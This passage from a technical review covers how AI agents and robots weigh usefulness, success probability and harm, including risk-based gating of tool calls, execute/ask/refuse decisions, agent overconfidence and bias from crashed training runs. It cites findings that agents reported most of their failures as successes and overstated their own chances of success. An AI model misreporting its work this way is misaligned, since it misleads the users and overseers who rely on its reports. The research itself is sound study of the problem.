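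Many robot systems have since dropped the fixed list of skills. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) describes a common design in which one model produces a rough plan, such as a series of waypoints, and another turns it into movements. In *DSWAM* (2026), the planner writes the next subtask in words every two seconds, based on recent video frames. Information about what the robot can do with an object is still used, but usually as an input to the model that generates the movements, according to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025). There may be no separate success score to multiply by the action's usefulness.

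Such systems depend heavily on detecting the results of their actions. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans a task, passes each movement to a lower-level model and monitors progress. According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, ER 2 was 91.3% accurate at detecting when an action should stop or was complete, but only 57.4% accurate at sorting a task's progress into five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%.

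Some recent work scores progress and reachability separately before combining them. In *Dream What I Can*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a planner to produce a series of images showing what the robot should achieve next. They choose the training images from videos by adding a bonus for progress on the task and subtracting a penalty for each transition that is hard to make. The penalty is based on the logarithm of a reachability score, so adding the penalties is equivalent to multiplying the scores along the sequence. The reachability score isn't quite a success probability, because it also falls when a transition takes longer. The full system succeeded on 91.2% of tasks in LIBERO-Long, a simulated benchmark of long manipulation tasks.

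### When a failed skill does damage

Noticing a failure and trying again works well if the robot has dropped a sponge, but less well if it has dropped a full glass, because trying again doesn't undo the spill.

Suppose a user has spilled a drink, and the robot can fetch a sponge or a fresh glass of water. The language model gives the glass a usefulness of 0.6 and the sponge 0.4. The robot has a 0.7 chance of delivering the glass and a 0.9 chance of delivering the sponge. Making progress is worth 1, and breaking a glass on the wet floor is worth −1.

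| Skill | u | p | Value if the skill fails | p × u | Full expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a sponge | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Carry a full glass | 0.6 | 0.7 | −1 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

With SayCan's formula, the robot chooses the glass, although the sponge's full expected value is three times as high. The sponge would still be better if the damage were less severe, as long as a broken glass counted as a loss of more than 0.2, a fifth of the value of progress. If the loss is 1, the robot should carry the glass only if the chance of success is above 0.85.

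Both skills fit the assumption that a failed skill makes no progress. But dropping a glass also creates a new problem, which a probability of progress can't reflect because it can't fall below 0. Training the value function better wouldn't help, because 0.7 may already be the right estimate.

### Pricing a software action before it runs

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, propose a program that sits between an agent and its tools and decides how carefully to treat each tool call. It estimates the probability that the call is wrong, which is 1 − p, and the harm this would do, h, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their product is the expected harm. The program then compares several ways of handling the call, such as running it directly, checking it first, trying it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) or asking a person to approve it. Each has a cost:

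cost = g × (1 − p) × h + λ × computing effort + μ × demand on people

Here g is the share of the risk that remains after the precaution, and λ and μ are the weights on computing and human attention. The program chooses the option with the lowest score.

Zhang and colleagues' simulation sets g at 1 for running the call directly, 0.42 for a check, 0.15 for a sandbox and 0.04 for human approval. The table applies these values to three calls that each have a 0.2 chance of being wrong, with λ = 0.02 and μ = 0.015.

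| Call | h | Run directly | Check | Sandbox | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search a database | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | not available | not available |
| Edit a record that can be restored | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | not available |
| Send a payment | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.10 | not available | 0.06 |

The search runs directly, the edit goes to the sandbox and the payment needs approval. A rule based only on the chance of error would treat all three alike.

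The simulation covered 20 sets of 120,000 actions, in runs of 20 actions. Of the actions, 58% only read data, 28% made reversible changes and 14% made irreversible ones. Zhang and colleagues gave the main methods the same computing budget and counted a run as harmful if at least one failed action had a consequence of 0.45 or more.

| Method | Harmful runs | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|
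| No precautions | 32.76% | 0% |
| Strongest precautions for the likeliest errors | 14.75% | 6.9% |
| Strongest precautions for the highest expected harm | 5.82% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 8.7% |

Most of the improvement over ranking by likely error therefore comes from considering harm at all. Ranking actions by the chance of error multiplied by the harm, (1 − p) × h, prevented slightly more harmful runs than CASEL, but it required human approval for about 45% more actions. The kind of precaution also mattered a great deal. When CASEL could only check actions, without a sandbox or human approval, 15.53% of runs were harmful.

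CASEL can also ask the user what they meant. In a separate test, a tenth of the actions rested on unclear instructions, so even a correctly executed call might be wrong. Asking about those instructions reduced harmful runs from 19.1% to 8.4%. The program asks whenever its estimate of ambiguity passes a fixed threshold, before it compares the other costs.

These results depend on the values of g, which Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than measured. They also depend on CASEL's estimates of harm. When those were half the true level, harmful runs rose to 18.8%. The formula leaves out an action's value if it succeeds, because CASEL receives an action that the agent has already chosen. CASEL can make a risky payment safer, but it can't identify a different action that would be worth more.

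### Execute, ask or refuse

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, applies similar reasoning to instructions for robots. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous, for example, if the robot has three types of bolt. The robot can execute the instruction, ask a question or refuse, and the operator fills in a table of what each choice would cost in each case. Derner used these values:

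| Choice | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

CATWAY chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. If an instruction is clear with probability 0.9 and unsafe with probability 0.1, executing it has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2. Asking has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, and refusing has an expected loss of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the robot asks.

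Comparing the first two rows of the table shows when executing is better than asking:

P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(infeasible) + 18 × P(unsafe)

If the only alternative to "clear" is "infeasible", the robot executes the instruction when it is more than 67% likely to be clear. If the only alternative is "unsafe", the threshold is about 95%. A fixed threshold would require the same confidence whether a mistake would waste a trip or injure someone.

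To get the probabilities, CATWAY asks a language model ten times which case applies and once for separate ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. It combines the answers using a statistical model that Derner fitted to 432 household instructions. Without refitting the model, he tested it on 441 other household instructions, 181 for a factory robot and a delivery robot, and 198 for a smart home. He used three small language models, each with and without a short reasoning step.

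| Method | Household | New robots | Smart home |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Prompt that states the costs | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Plain prompt | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |
| Agent without a safeguard | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |

The figures are average losses per instruction. Telling a model the costs helped, but less than calculating the choice from estimated probabilities. On each test outside the household ones, CATWAY's advantage over the prompt that stated the costs was statistically significant in only two of six model set-ups. CATWAY also needs eleven model answers per decision instead of one.

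CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any model. The other methods also rarely executed them, and the prompt with stated costs did so in 4 of 852 decisions. CATWAY executed only 72% of clear household instructions at once, compared with 92% for the plain prompt.

The tests covered decisions about written instructions, without a robot carrying them out. CATWAY's probabilities concern whether the robot should follow an instruction, not whether its grip will hold. The instruction "Bring me the full glass" may be clear and permitted, and following it may still have a 0.3 chance of breaking the glass. An operator could add a column to the table for that outcome, but the system would also need something like SayCan's value function to estimate how likely the outcome is.

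### Asking for a single number

A language model can also give a combined score directly. *WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) used such scores to select training data for web-browsing agents. Its grader, OpenAI's o4-mini, receives the task, earlier screenshots and an action the agent hasn't yet carried out. It is told to assess the best outcome if the action executes as intended, the worst outcome if it goes wrong, and how likely each is. After considering alternative actions, it gives one whole number from 0 to 10, labelled "Expected value".

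The reasoning covers p, v and f, but no formula connects them to the final score. The scale runs from 0, for certain failure or an irreversible error, to 10, for certain success with no better alternative. An action can't score above 6 if a better one is available, so the score isn't a true expected value, which doesn't depend on the alternatives. The score also partly measures how good the choice was, which is useful for deciding what another agent should imitate.

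He and colleagues kept only steps that scored above 5. A person who graded 100 steps agreed with the model on whether 73 of them met this cutoff. Most disagreements were over steps that the person accepted and the model rejected, often because they were exploratory.

The grades still improved training. Even in successful runs, more than half of the steps scored below 5. A small model that learned only from the better steps completed 43.4% of tasks on WebVoyager, a test on live websites, compared with 32.6% for one that learned from every step of the successful runs. Cutoffs of 4, 6 and 8 gave similar results to 5, so the exact cutoff seems to matter little for training. An agent that had to weigh a small chance of serious damage would need a more precise scale.

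### Measuring the chance of finishing

Researchers can estimate an agent's chance of success by rerunning the agent rather than asking a model for its opinion. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) define the prefix value of a step as the probability that the agent completes the task if it continues from there with its remaining budget of steps. To estimate it, they rebuild the state of the computer after that step, let the agent continue many times and record how often it succeeds. A fall in the prefix value from one step to the next shows how much the later step reduced the agent's chances.

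They did this for 47 failed runs of one coding agent and 60 of a weaker one, using about 330 to 350 reruns for each failed run. In one case, the agent ran a file search that worked, but it drew the wrong conclusion from the search and went to the wrong part of the code. Nine of 32 reruns succeeded when started just before the search, compared with none of 32 when started just after it.

An agent can use prefix values to decide when to start again. A fresh attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success within the remaining budget exceeds the current prefix value by a set margin. With a margin of 0.1, Shen and colleagues estimated that this rule would raise the stronger agent's success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, assuming that it never restarted a run that would have succeeded. When they restarted the agent at the chosen points, it succeeded in 39% of 240 restarts, compared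 with an estimated 26% if it had continued.

Four language models that read the transcripts and marked the first mistake were much less useful. At 66% of the steps they marked, the agent's chance of success hadn't fallen. Restarting at those steps would have lowered the overall success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points. These models did a different task from the WebSTAR grader, but the result is a reason to check such judgments against actual outcomes.

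An agent that has to choose its next action now can't wait for hundreds of reruns. The method also works only if researchers can rebuild the state, which they can do for a software project but not for a broken glass. A prefix value is a probability of success, so it doesn't measure how much harm a failed run does.

### Separate scores or one

A combined score is enough to rank actions if it is accurate, and it may be easier to obtain than separate estimates of usefulness and success probability. Designers who keep the two estimates separate do so mainly to see what went wrong.

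Ahn and colleagues traced 65% of SayCan's errors to the language model and 35% to the value function. When they added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly but carried out only 33% of them. A better language model would not have prevented those failures, because the robot's movements were at fault. In other cases, worse planning caused failures. When they replaced the language model PaLM with an older one, FLAN, and kept the same skills, correct plans fell from 84% to 70% and completed requests from 74% to 61%.

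A single number can hide this difference. The coding agent's prefix value fell to zero after a file search, but it would also have done so if the search had crashed. Shen and colleagues had to read the transcript to learn that the agent had misunderstood the result.

Scoring usefulness and chance of success separately can also make it easier to reuse part of a system on a different robot. In *VAMOS*, Guaman Castro, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) use one model to propose paths to a destination and another to estimate whether a particular robot can cross the ground along each path. A robot with legs may be able to take stairs that a robot with wheels can't. They used the same path planner on both kinds of robot and changed only the second model, which they had trained in simulation. On a single robot, rejecting paths it couldn't follow tripled the success rate.

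In the kitchen example, suppose a new robot has a steadier hand and a 0.95 chance of delivering the glass. If the designers have stored u = 0.6 separately, they can recalculate the expected value as 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.52, which is now higher than the sponge's. If they have stored only the old total of 0.12, they have to estimate it again from scratch. Storing penalties separately helps in the same way. If the operator of CATWAY lowers the penalty for executing an unsafe instruction from 20 to 10, the decision for the instruction that is 90% likely to be clear changes from "ask" to "execute", with no change to the probabilities.

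Usefulness and the chance of success are not fully separate, though, because usefulness often depends on how the robot completes a skill, not only on whether it does. In the hook example, both grips count as success, but one makes the next step much harder. A different gripper could therefore change both the usefulness of picking up the hook and the chance of doing so. A new robot may also change the value of failure, because a taller one drops the glass from a greater height.

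Separate scores also don't determine which action an agent should choose. VAMOS can take the path with the highest estimated chance of passage, which is reasonable when every path leads to the same place and getting stuck is about equally bad on each. The sponge and the glass differ in how useful they are and in how bad failure would be, so the kitchen robot has to account for both as well as the chance of success. Neither of SayCan's two scores includes the value of failure.

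## Estimating the chance of success

SayCan used a separate model to estimate p. For a software agent, the easiest way to estimate p is to ask the language model how likely it is to succeed, but the answer can be badly wrong. Even if the agent knows exactly what success and failure are worth, an error in p can change which action scores highest on full expected value, or put the estimate on the wrong side of an action's break-even probability.

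### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's estimates are calibrated if they match how often it succeeds. It should complete about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 0.7 chance of success. Discrimination is the agent's ability to give higher estimates to tasks it will complete than to those it will fail.

An agent can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and pass 50. The first gives every task a 0.5 chance, so its calibration is perfect, but its estimates don't distinguish the tasks it will pass from those it will fail. The second gives 0.9 to every task it will pass and 0.8 to every task it will fail. Its discrimination is perfect, but its calibration is poor because its estimates average 0.85 and it passes only half the tasks.

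According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the estimates into bins, find the gap between the average estimate and the success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of estimates in its bin. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better.

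| Agent | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every task 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gives 0.9 to passes and 0.8 to failures | 0.45 | 1 | 0.325 |

If both agents are offered contracts that pay $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, the break-even probability is 0.5 and neither agent makes a profit. The first has no reason to prefer one contract to another, and the second accepts them all. Someone who notices that the second agent is overconfident can have it accept only contracts it rates above 0.85, and it will then earn $50. No such rule can make the first agent profitable, but its estimates still have some use, because they would correctly lead it to refuse a contract that cost $2 for failure.

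In practice, well-calibrated estimates can fail to distinguish successes from failures, and estimates that distinguish them better can be less well calibrated. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) tested small coding models, including one that passed 22.5% of its command-line tasks. Estimates based on the probabilities this model gave its own words had a calibration error of only 0.006, but their AUROC was 0.48, where 0.5 is chance level. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of judging finished runs on software tasks. The first used the probability that a second language model gave to the agent's final action. These estimates clustered near the overall success rate, so their calibration error was 0.10 and their AUROC 0.47. Asking the second model directly gave a worse calibration error, 0.18, but a better AUROC, 0.66.

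### Contracts that cost a dollar to fail

In the first of three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, although most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail. Overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

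The second experiment tested whether the models used their estimates well. Each model received 512 sequences of nine contracts, which paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for an incorrect one. It estimated its chance of success on each contract, then accepted or declined. It could see earlier contracts and their results and learn from them. Barkan and colleagues drew half the tasks from a set that every model had solved and half from a set that every model had failed. Accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per contract.

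Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to be selective, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. It got no better at telling which tasks it would succeed at. Its estimates fell only slightly, but many dropped below the level at which it would accept an offer. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. All the models were still overconfident after nine contracts.

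The poor decisions came mainly from the models overestimating their chance of success. For each level of profit so far, Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold in the estimated chance of success above which a model accepted and below which it declined. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of the model's decisions, so they concluded that the models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates.

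The thresholds also implied that the models were averse to risk. A model that maximized average profit would accept any contract with a stated chance of success above 0.5. One that accepts only above 0.7 gives a dollar lost about 2.3 times (0.7 / 0.3) the weight of a dollar gained. But a model that reports 70% and acts as if the chance were 50% would make the same choices. Any steady threshold between 0 and 1 also fits with preferring more money to less, so the result is mainly evidence that the models acted consistently on the estimates they gave.

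In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks and gave a new estimate after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. These models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would pass, which at first improved their discrimination, but then slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

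### Judging finished work

Seeing the finished work doesn't solve the problem either. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent built on the same model then read each finished patch (a set of code changes) and estimated the chance that it was correct. This agent could explore the code but not run it.

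| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

Suppose that submitting a patch earns $1 if it is correct and costs $1 if it isn't. Gemini's average estimate of 77% gives an expected gain of 0.77 − 0.23 = $0.54, but its actual success rate of 22% gives an expected loss of 0.78 − 0.22 = $0.56. Gemini's estimates before it started work averaged 99%. If an agent uses 0.99 for every action, its expected value is 0.99 × v + 0.01 × f, where v is the value if the action succeeds and f is the value if it fails. This is almost the same as v unless failure is extremely bad.

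Telling the second agent to look for bugs lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad patches. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates lowered the error to 0.01, but it can't add information about which patches are good. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for bad patches, though with only 100 tasks this could be due to chance.

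A drop in confidence during a run didn't predict failure either. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% one quarter of the way through a run to 17% at the three-quarter mark, and it fell slightly more on runs that succeeded than on runs that failed. An agent that quit when its confidence dropped would have been at least as likely to abandon a run that was going to succeed as one that was going to fail.

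### Results on newer models

Several models from 2026 are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their chance of success before they began command-line tasks. The strongest, GLM-5.2, overestimated its chance by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the two much smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

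King and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to judge finished runs by three other recent models. On office tasks, which those models completed 39% of the time, the judge's estimates had a calibration error of 0.58 and an AUROC of 0.50. The researchers then broke "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims, such as "the bug is gone" and "no new bugs appeared", and multiplied the estimates for each claim. This reduced the calibration error to 0.24 and raised the AUROC to 0.67. Multiplying assumes that the claims are independent, and it lowers the overall estimate even when every claim looks likely. Five claims at 0.9 each give 0.59, so some of the improvement may come from lower estimates in general. On runs by Claude Opus 4.7, the same method, with a different model as judge, improved calibration but made discrimination worse.

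An agent also has to estimate its running time, because v and f are net of costs. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) compared two models' predicted running times with their actual ones. On a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted an average of 99 minutes and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 and took 17.5. Both predicted roughly an hour and a half for most tasks, however long the task took, so Opus was about right on average but could barely tell short tasks from long ones.

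Overconfidence can also make failure more wasteful. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested agents on tasks they lacked the means to complete. The agents often carried on anyway, and running until they failed used 2.3 to 5 times as much text as stopping early.

### Training confidence against outcomes

An agent can learn to give better estimates if its training rewards them. The reward has to make honesty the best policy, which is the purpose of a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. One example, based on the Brier score, is

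reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance is 0.2, saying 0.2 earns 0.84 on average, saying 0 earns 0.80 and saying 0.8 earns 0.48. A rule that subtracts the plain difference between c and Y isn't proper. Under that rule, saying 0.2 earns 0.68 and saying 0 earns 0.80, so the forecaster does better to exaggerate.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) applied this to a small language model that carries out household tasks in a text game. The agent states its confidence with every action. It attempts each task six times, and training scores every stated confidence against the final result of that attempt. Earlier methods scored confidence against whether the current answer or step was correct. Hathidara tested four versions of the reward, each with a small extra term that affected how widely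 the estimates spread.

The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, with no drop in the share of tasks the agent completed. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. A forecaster that always predicted 0.057 would have almost no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.054, while the trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054.

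The agent did learn something about individual tasks. With training, its AUROC on the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the tenth of early steps where it was most confident, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

But it didn't get detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task. In a second text game, this ability did improve in the early steps. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) explains that knowing which tasks are hard helps to decide whether to attempt a task or which model to give it to, but deciding whether to step in during a run requires knowing whether that run is going wrong. An agent choosing between two actions in the same task also needs more than an estimate of how hard the task is.

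### Simulated outcomes

A designer can simulate an action many times and count how often it works, instead of asking for a probability. Some robots could do this with a world model, a program that learns to predict what happens after an action, often as a video. The count is misleading if the world model seldom shows failure, even for actions that would fail in reality.

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 versions of robot world models. It altered actions that would normally succeed so that they should fail, for example by loosening the robot's grip or making it let go too early. Individual models correctly showed failure in 12.8% to 87.2% of cases. The highest-scoring model showed the robot completing only 58% of normal tasks, so part of its score may come from showing failure more often in general.

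Robot training data consists mostly of successful demonstrations, and further training on such data made one model worse at showing failures. The share of failures it showed correctly fell from 48.7% to 23.1%, while the share of normal tasks it showed the robot completing rose from 14% to 92%. A larger version of the model showed only 12.8% of failures, both with and without the extra training.

If a simulator turns a share m of failures into successes and shows real successes correctly, the estimated chance of success is

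p + (1 − p) × m

The table applies MiraBench's best and worst rates to the coding agent's three options for speeding up a web service.

| Option | v | True expected value | Simulator shows 87.2% of failures | Simulator shows 12.8% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rewrite the search code | 100 | 40 | 47.7 | 92.3 |
| B: reorganise the live database | 80 | 38 | 43.4 | 74.6 |
| C: store common answers | 50 | 47.5 | 47.8 | 49.7 |

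With the better simulator, C still ranks first, but narrowly. With the worse one, the options rank in the same order as their values given success, even though the agent used the formula for full expected value. If m were 1, the two scores would be identical.

A world model can learn about failure if its training data includes failures. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, trained one for text games on every step their agent took, including rejected commands and steps from failed runs. It predicts the game's next message, and a second model, the critic, estimates the chance of success from there. In one task, the agent had to select a non-living thing and move it into a box. The game allowed the agent to select air, but this made the task impossible because air can't be moved. Critics from three training runs gave this action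 a value of 0.03 to 0.34, compared with 0.54 to 0.80 for walking to the hallway. When the researchers continued the game from each choice, none of 24 attempts succeeded after selecting air, while 19 of 24 succeeded after walking to the hallway.

Using these predictions in training raised the agent's success rate on a set of science tasks from 39.3% to 52.9%. The world model had to keep learning, because a better agent reaches new situations and tries new actions. In a single run with a world model that stopped learning early, the agent succeeded on 38.7% of tasks.

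### Whether to leave out a noisy estimate

A designer who leaves p out because of such errors, and ranks actions by v alone, is in effect assuming that every action has the same chance of success. The choice is therefore between a noisy estimate of p and that assumption.

Suppose one action is worth 100 if it succeeds, another is worth 80, and failure is worth 0. Each estimate of p is either 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, with equal probability and independently of the other. If both actions really have a 0.6 chance of success, the first is better, with an expected value of 60 against 48. Ranking by v always picks the first, while ranking by expected value with the noisy estimates picks the second a quarter of the time, when the estimates are 0.4 for the first and 0.8 for the second. If the true chances are 0.3 and 0.7, the second action is better, by 56 to 30. Ranking by v then always picks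 the wrong action, while ranking by the estimated expected value still does so only a quarter of the time.

| True chances of success | Average loss, ranking by v | Average loss, using noisy estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 26 | 6.5 |

So leaving out p is better if actions seldom differ much in their chance of success. In this example, the noisy estimates are worth using if more than about 13% of choices are of the second kind.

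The critic that Gao and colleagues trained gave noisy but useful estimates. After 24 rounds of training on household tasks, it ordered only 57% of action pairs correctly. Yet the agent succeeded 70.4% of the time when the critic chose among four proposed actions using the actual next state of the game, compared with 56.9% when the agent took the most commonly proposed action. With predicted next states, it succeeded 66.4% of the time. Most pairs had nearly equal scores. In the 12 pairs where one action had always led to success and the other never had, the critic ordered 11 correctly. Gao and colleagues therefore gave comparisons more weight when similar ones had led to better results in earlier games, and no weight when they hadn't.

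Leaving out p is more dangerous when the agent has to decide whether to act at all. Suppose reorganising the database has a 0.3 chance of success, and the agent's estimates for individual cases are worthless. If the agent scores the action by v alone, it gets 80 and reorganises the database. If it uses the average success rate, it gets 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × (−60) = −18 and doesn't. An agent that knew only Gemini's overall success rate of 22% would similarly decline every $1 contract and avoid the average loss of $0.56.

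A bad estimate can still be worse than a simple rule, such as rejecting everything. King and colleagues scored decisions to accept or reject an agent's work across many levels of risk, with 0 for rejecting everything. On the office tasks, decisions based on GPT-5.6 Sol's direct estimates scored −2.48. Ignoring the chance of failure wouldn't have helped, because the agent would then have accepted everything. Decisions based on estimates built from smaller claims scored 0.06, slightly better than rejecting everything.

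An average success rate is only useful if it comes from checked results. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested agents on tasks in everyday apps and found that, among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures had been reported as successes. If such an agent succeeds 60% of the time and relies on its own reports, it will calculate a success rate of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.758, or about 90%. Language models that judged the same runs did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 at best.

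## Failures the agent did not cause, in training and benchmarks

An agent's success rate can mislead even when somebody checks every result, because some failures have nothing to do with the agent. A server may crash or a disk may fill up while the agent is doing well. This matters a great deal in training, because the agent's behaviour changes in response to its scores. The people running the training can count a crashed run as a failure, in which case the agent may lose credit for good actions, or they can leave it out, which means scoring the agent's actions by what they are worth when nothing crashes.

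### Scoring each run against its group

Many agents learn by reinforcement learning from rollouts, which are complete runs of an agent on a task. When a rollout ends, a program scores it, for example with 1 if the agent's code passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. Training then adjusts the model to make the actions in high-scoring rollouts more likely and those in low-scoring rollouts less likely.

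A score needs something to compare it with, since 0.6 may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the agent attempts the same task several times, and each run's score is its result relative to the rest of the group. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, used this method with groups of 32 runs. The relative score is called the advantage:

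advantage = (score of the run − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes a run's actions more likely if the run's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If four runs out of eight succeed, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If all eight runs get the same score, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

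Now suppose the server crashes during one of the four runs that would have succeeded.

| | Three successful runs | Four failed runs | Crashed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| If there had been no crash | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Crash scored as 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Crashed run dropped from the group | +1.15 | −0.87 | none |

If the crash counts as 0, training makes the actions in that run less likely, although they were good.

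Crashes distort training most on tasks the agent has already mastered. If one of eight runs crashes and the other seven succeed, scoring the crash as 0 gives that run an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38. Without the crash, all eight would have succeeded and the group would have had no effect on the agent. As Pu and colleagues' agent improved, groups in which every run succeeded became more common. Late in training, crashes scored as 0 could therefore make up a large part of what an agent learns from.

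### When crashed runs can be left out

Dropping crashed runs is right if the crashes are independent of what the agent did and how well it was doing. If a power cut ends 10% of runs at random, the remaining 90% are a fair sample. Scoring the lost runs as 0 would lower every action's average by a tenth and leave the ranking of the actions unchanged. But it would also add noise, so the agent would need more runs to learn the same thing.

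The case is different when the agent's actions affect the chance of a crash. Suppose action X crashes the sandbox half the time and earns 1 otherwise, while action Y always earns 0.8.

| | Average for X | Average for Y | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed runs dropped | 1 | 0.8 | X |
| Crashed runs scored as 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Y |

In a group with four runs of each action, two of the X runs crash on average. If the training system drops them, the mean of the other six is 0.87, with X above it and Y below it. The agent then learns to choose X and crashes the sandbox in half its runs. If the crashes count as 0, the mean is 0.65 and X's average is below that, so the agent learns to choose Y. X would be better only if it crashed less than 20% of the time.

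Scoring a crash as 0 isn't always right either. If a crash also destroys an hour of the user's work, it may be worth −1, which makes X's full expected value 0. But if X crashes only because the training sandbox has less memory than the users' computers, X is worth 1 in actual use, and dropping the crashes gives the right ranking.

Repeating a crashed run doesn't remove the bias. If the system repeats each crashed run until one finishes, every X run that counts still has a score of 1.

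The bias also has a statistical explanation. Subtracting the average of other runs doesn't bias training as long as that average doesn't depend on the action being scored. *FC-SWE* (2026) describes a training method that breaks this condition. The agent gets another attempt after a failure, and all the attempts at a task form one group. Later attempts exist only if earlier ones failed, so the makeup of the group depends on the results, and the usual guarantee against bias no longer applies. Dropping crashed runs causes a similar problem if the agent's actions affect which runs crash.

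Even random faults may depend on the agent, because a longer run has more chances to meet one. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into agent training with a probability of 0.5%, but these hit about 9% of runs and visibly affected the agent's results on validation tasks. With a 0.5% risk per step, a 20-step run has a 90% chance of finishing without a fault, and a 100-step run has a 61% chance. Suppose an approach succeeds after 20 steps half the time and fails after 100 steps the other half. Its true success rate is 50%, but its success rate among runs without a fault is 60%, because faults remove more of the long, unsuccessful runs.

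Medical researchers face a similar choice when patients in a trial stop taking their assigned treatment. They can analyse patients as assigned, which keeps everyone in their original group and is called intention-to-treat analysis, or as treated, which groups patients by what they actually took. Suppose a useless drug has unpleasant side effects, and the sickest patients stop taking it. Those who continue were healthier to begin with, so analysing patients as treated makes the drug look effective. Analysing them as assigned avoids this error, but it measures the effect of prescribing the drug, which can be smaller than the effect of taking it. Dropping crashed runs is like analysing patients as treated, and keeping them is like analysing patients as assigned. The comparison isn't exact, because researchers can often find out what happened to a patient who stopped treatment. A crashed run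 has no result, so somebody has to choose a score for it.

### Where training teams draw the line

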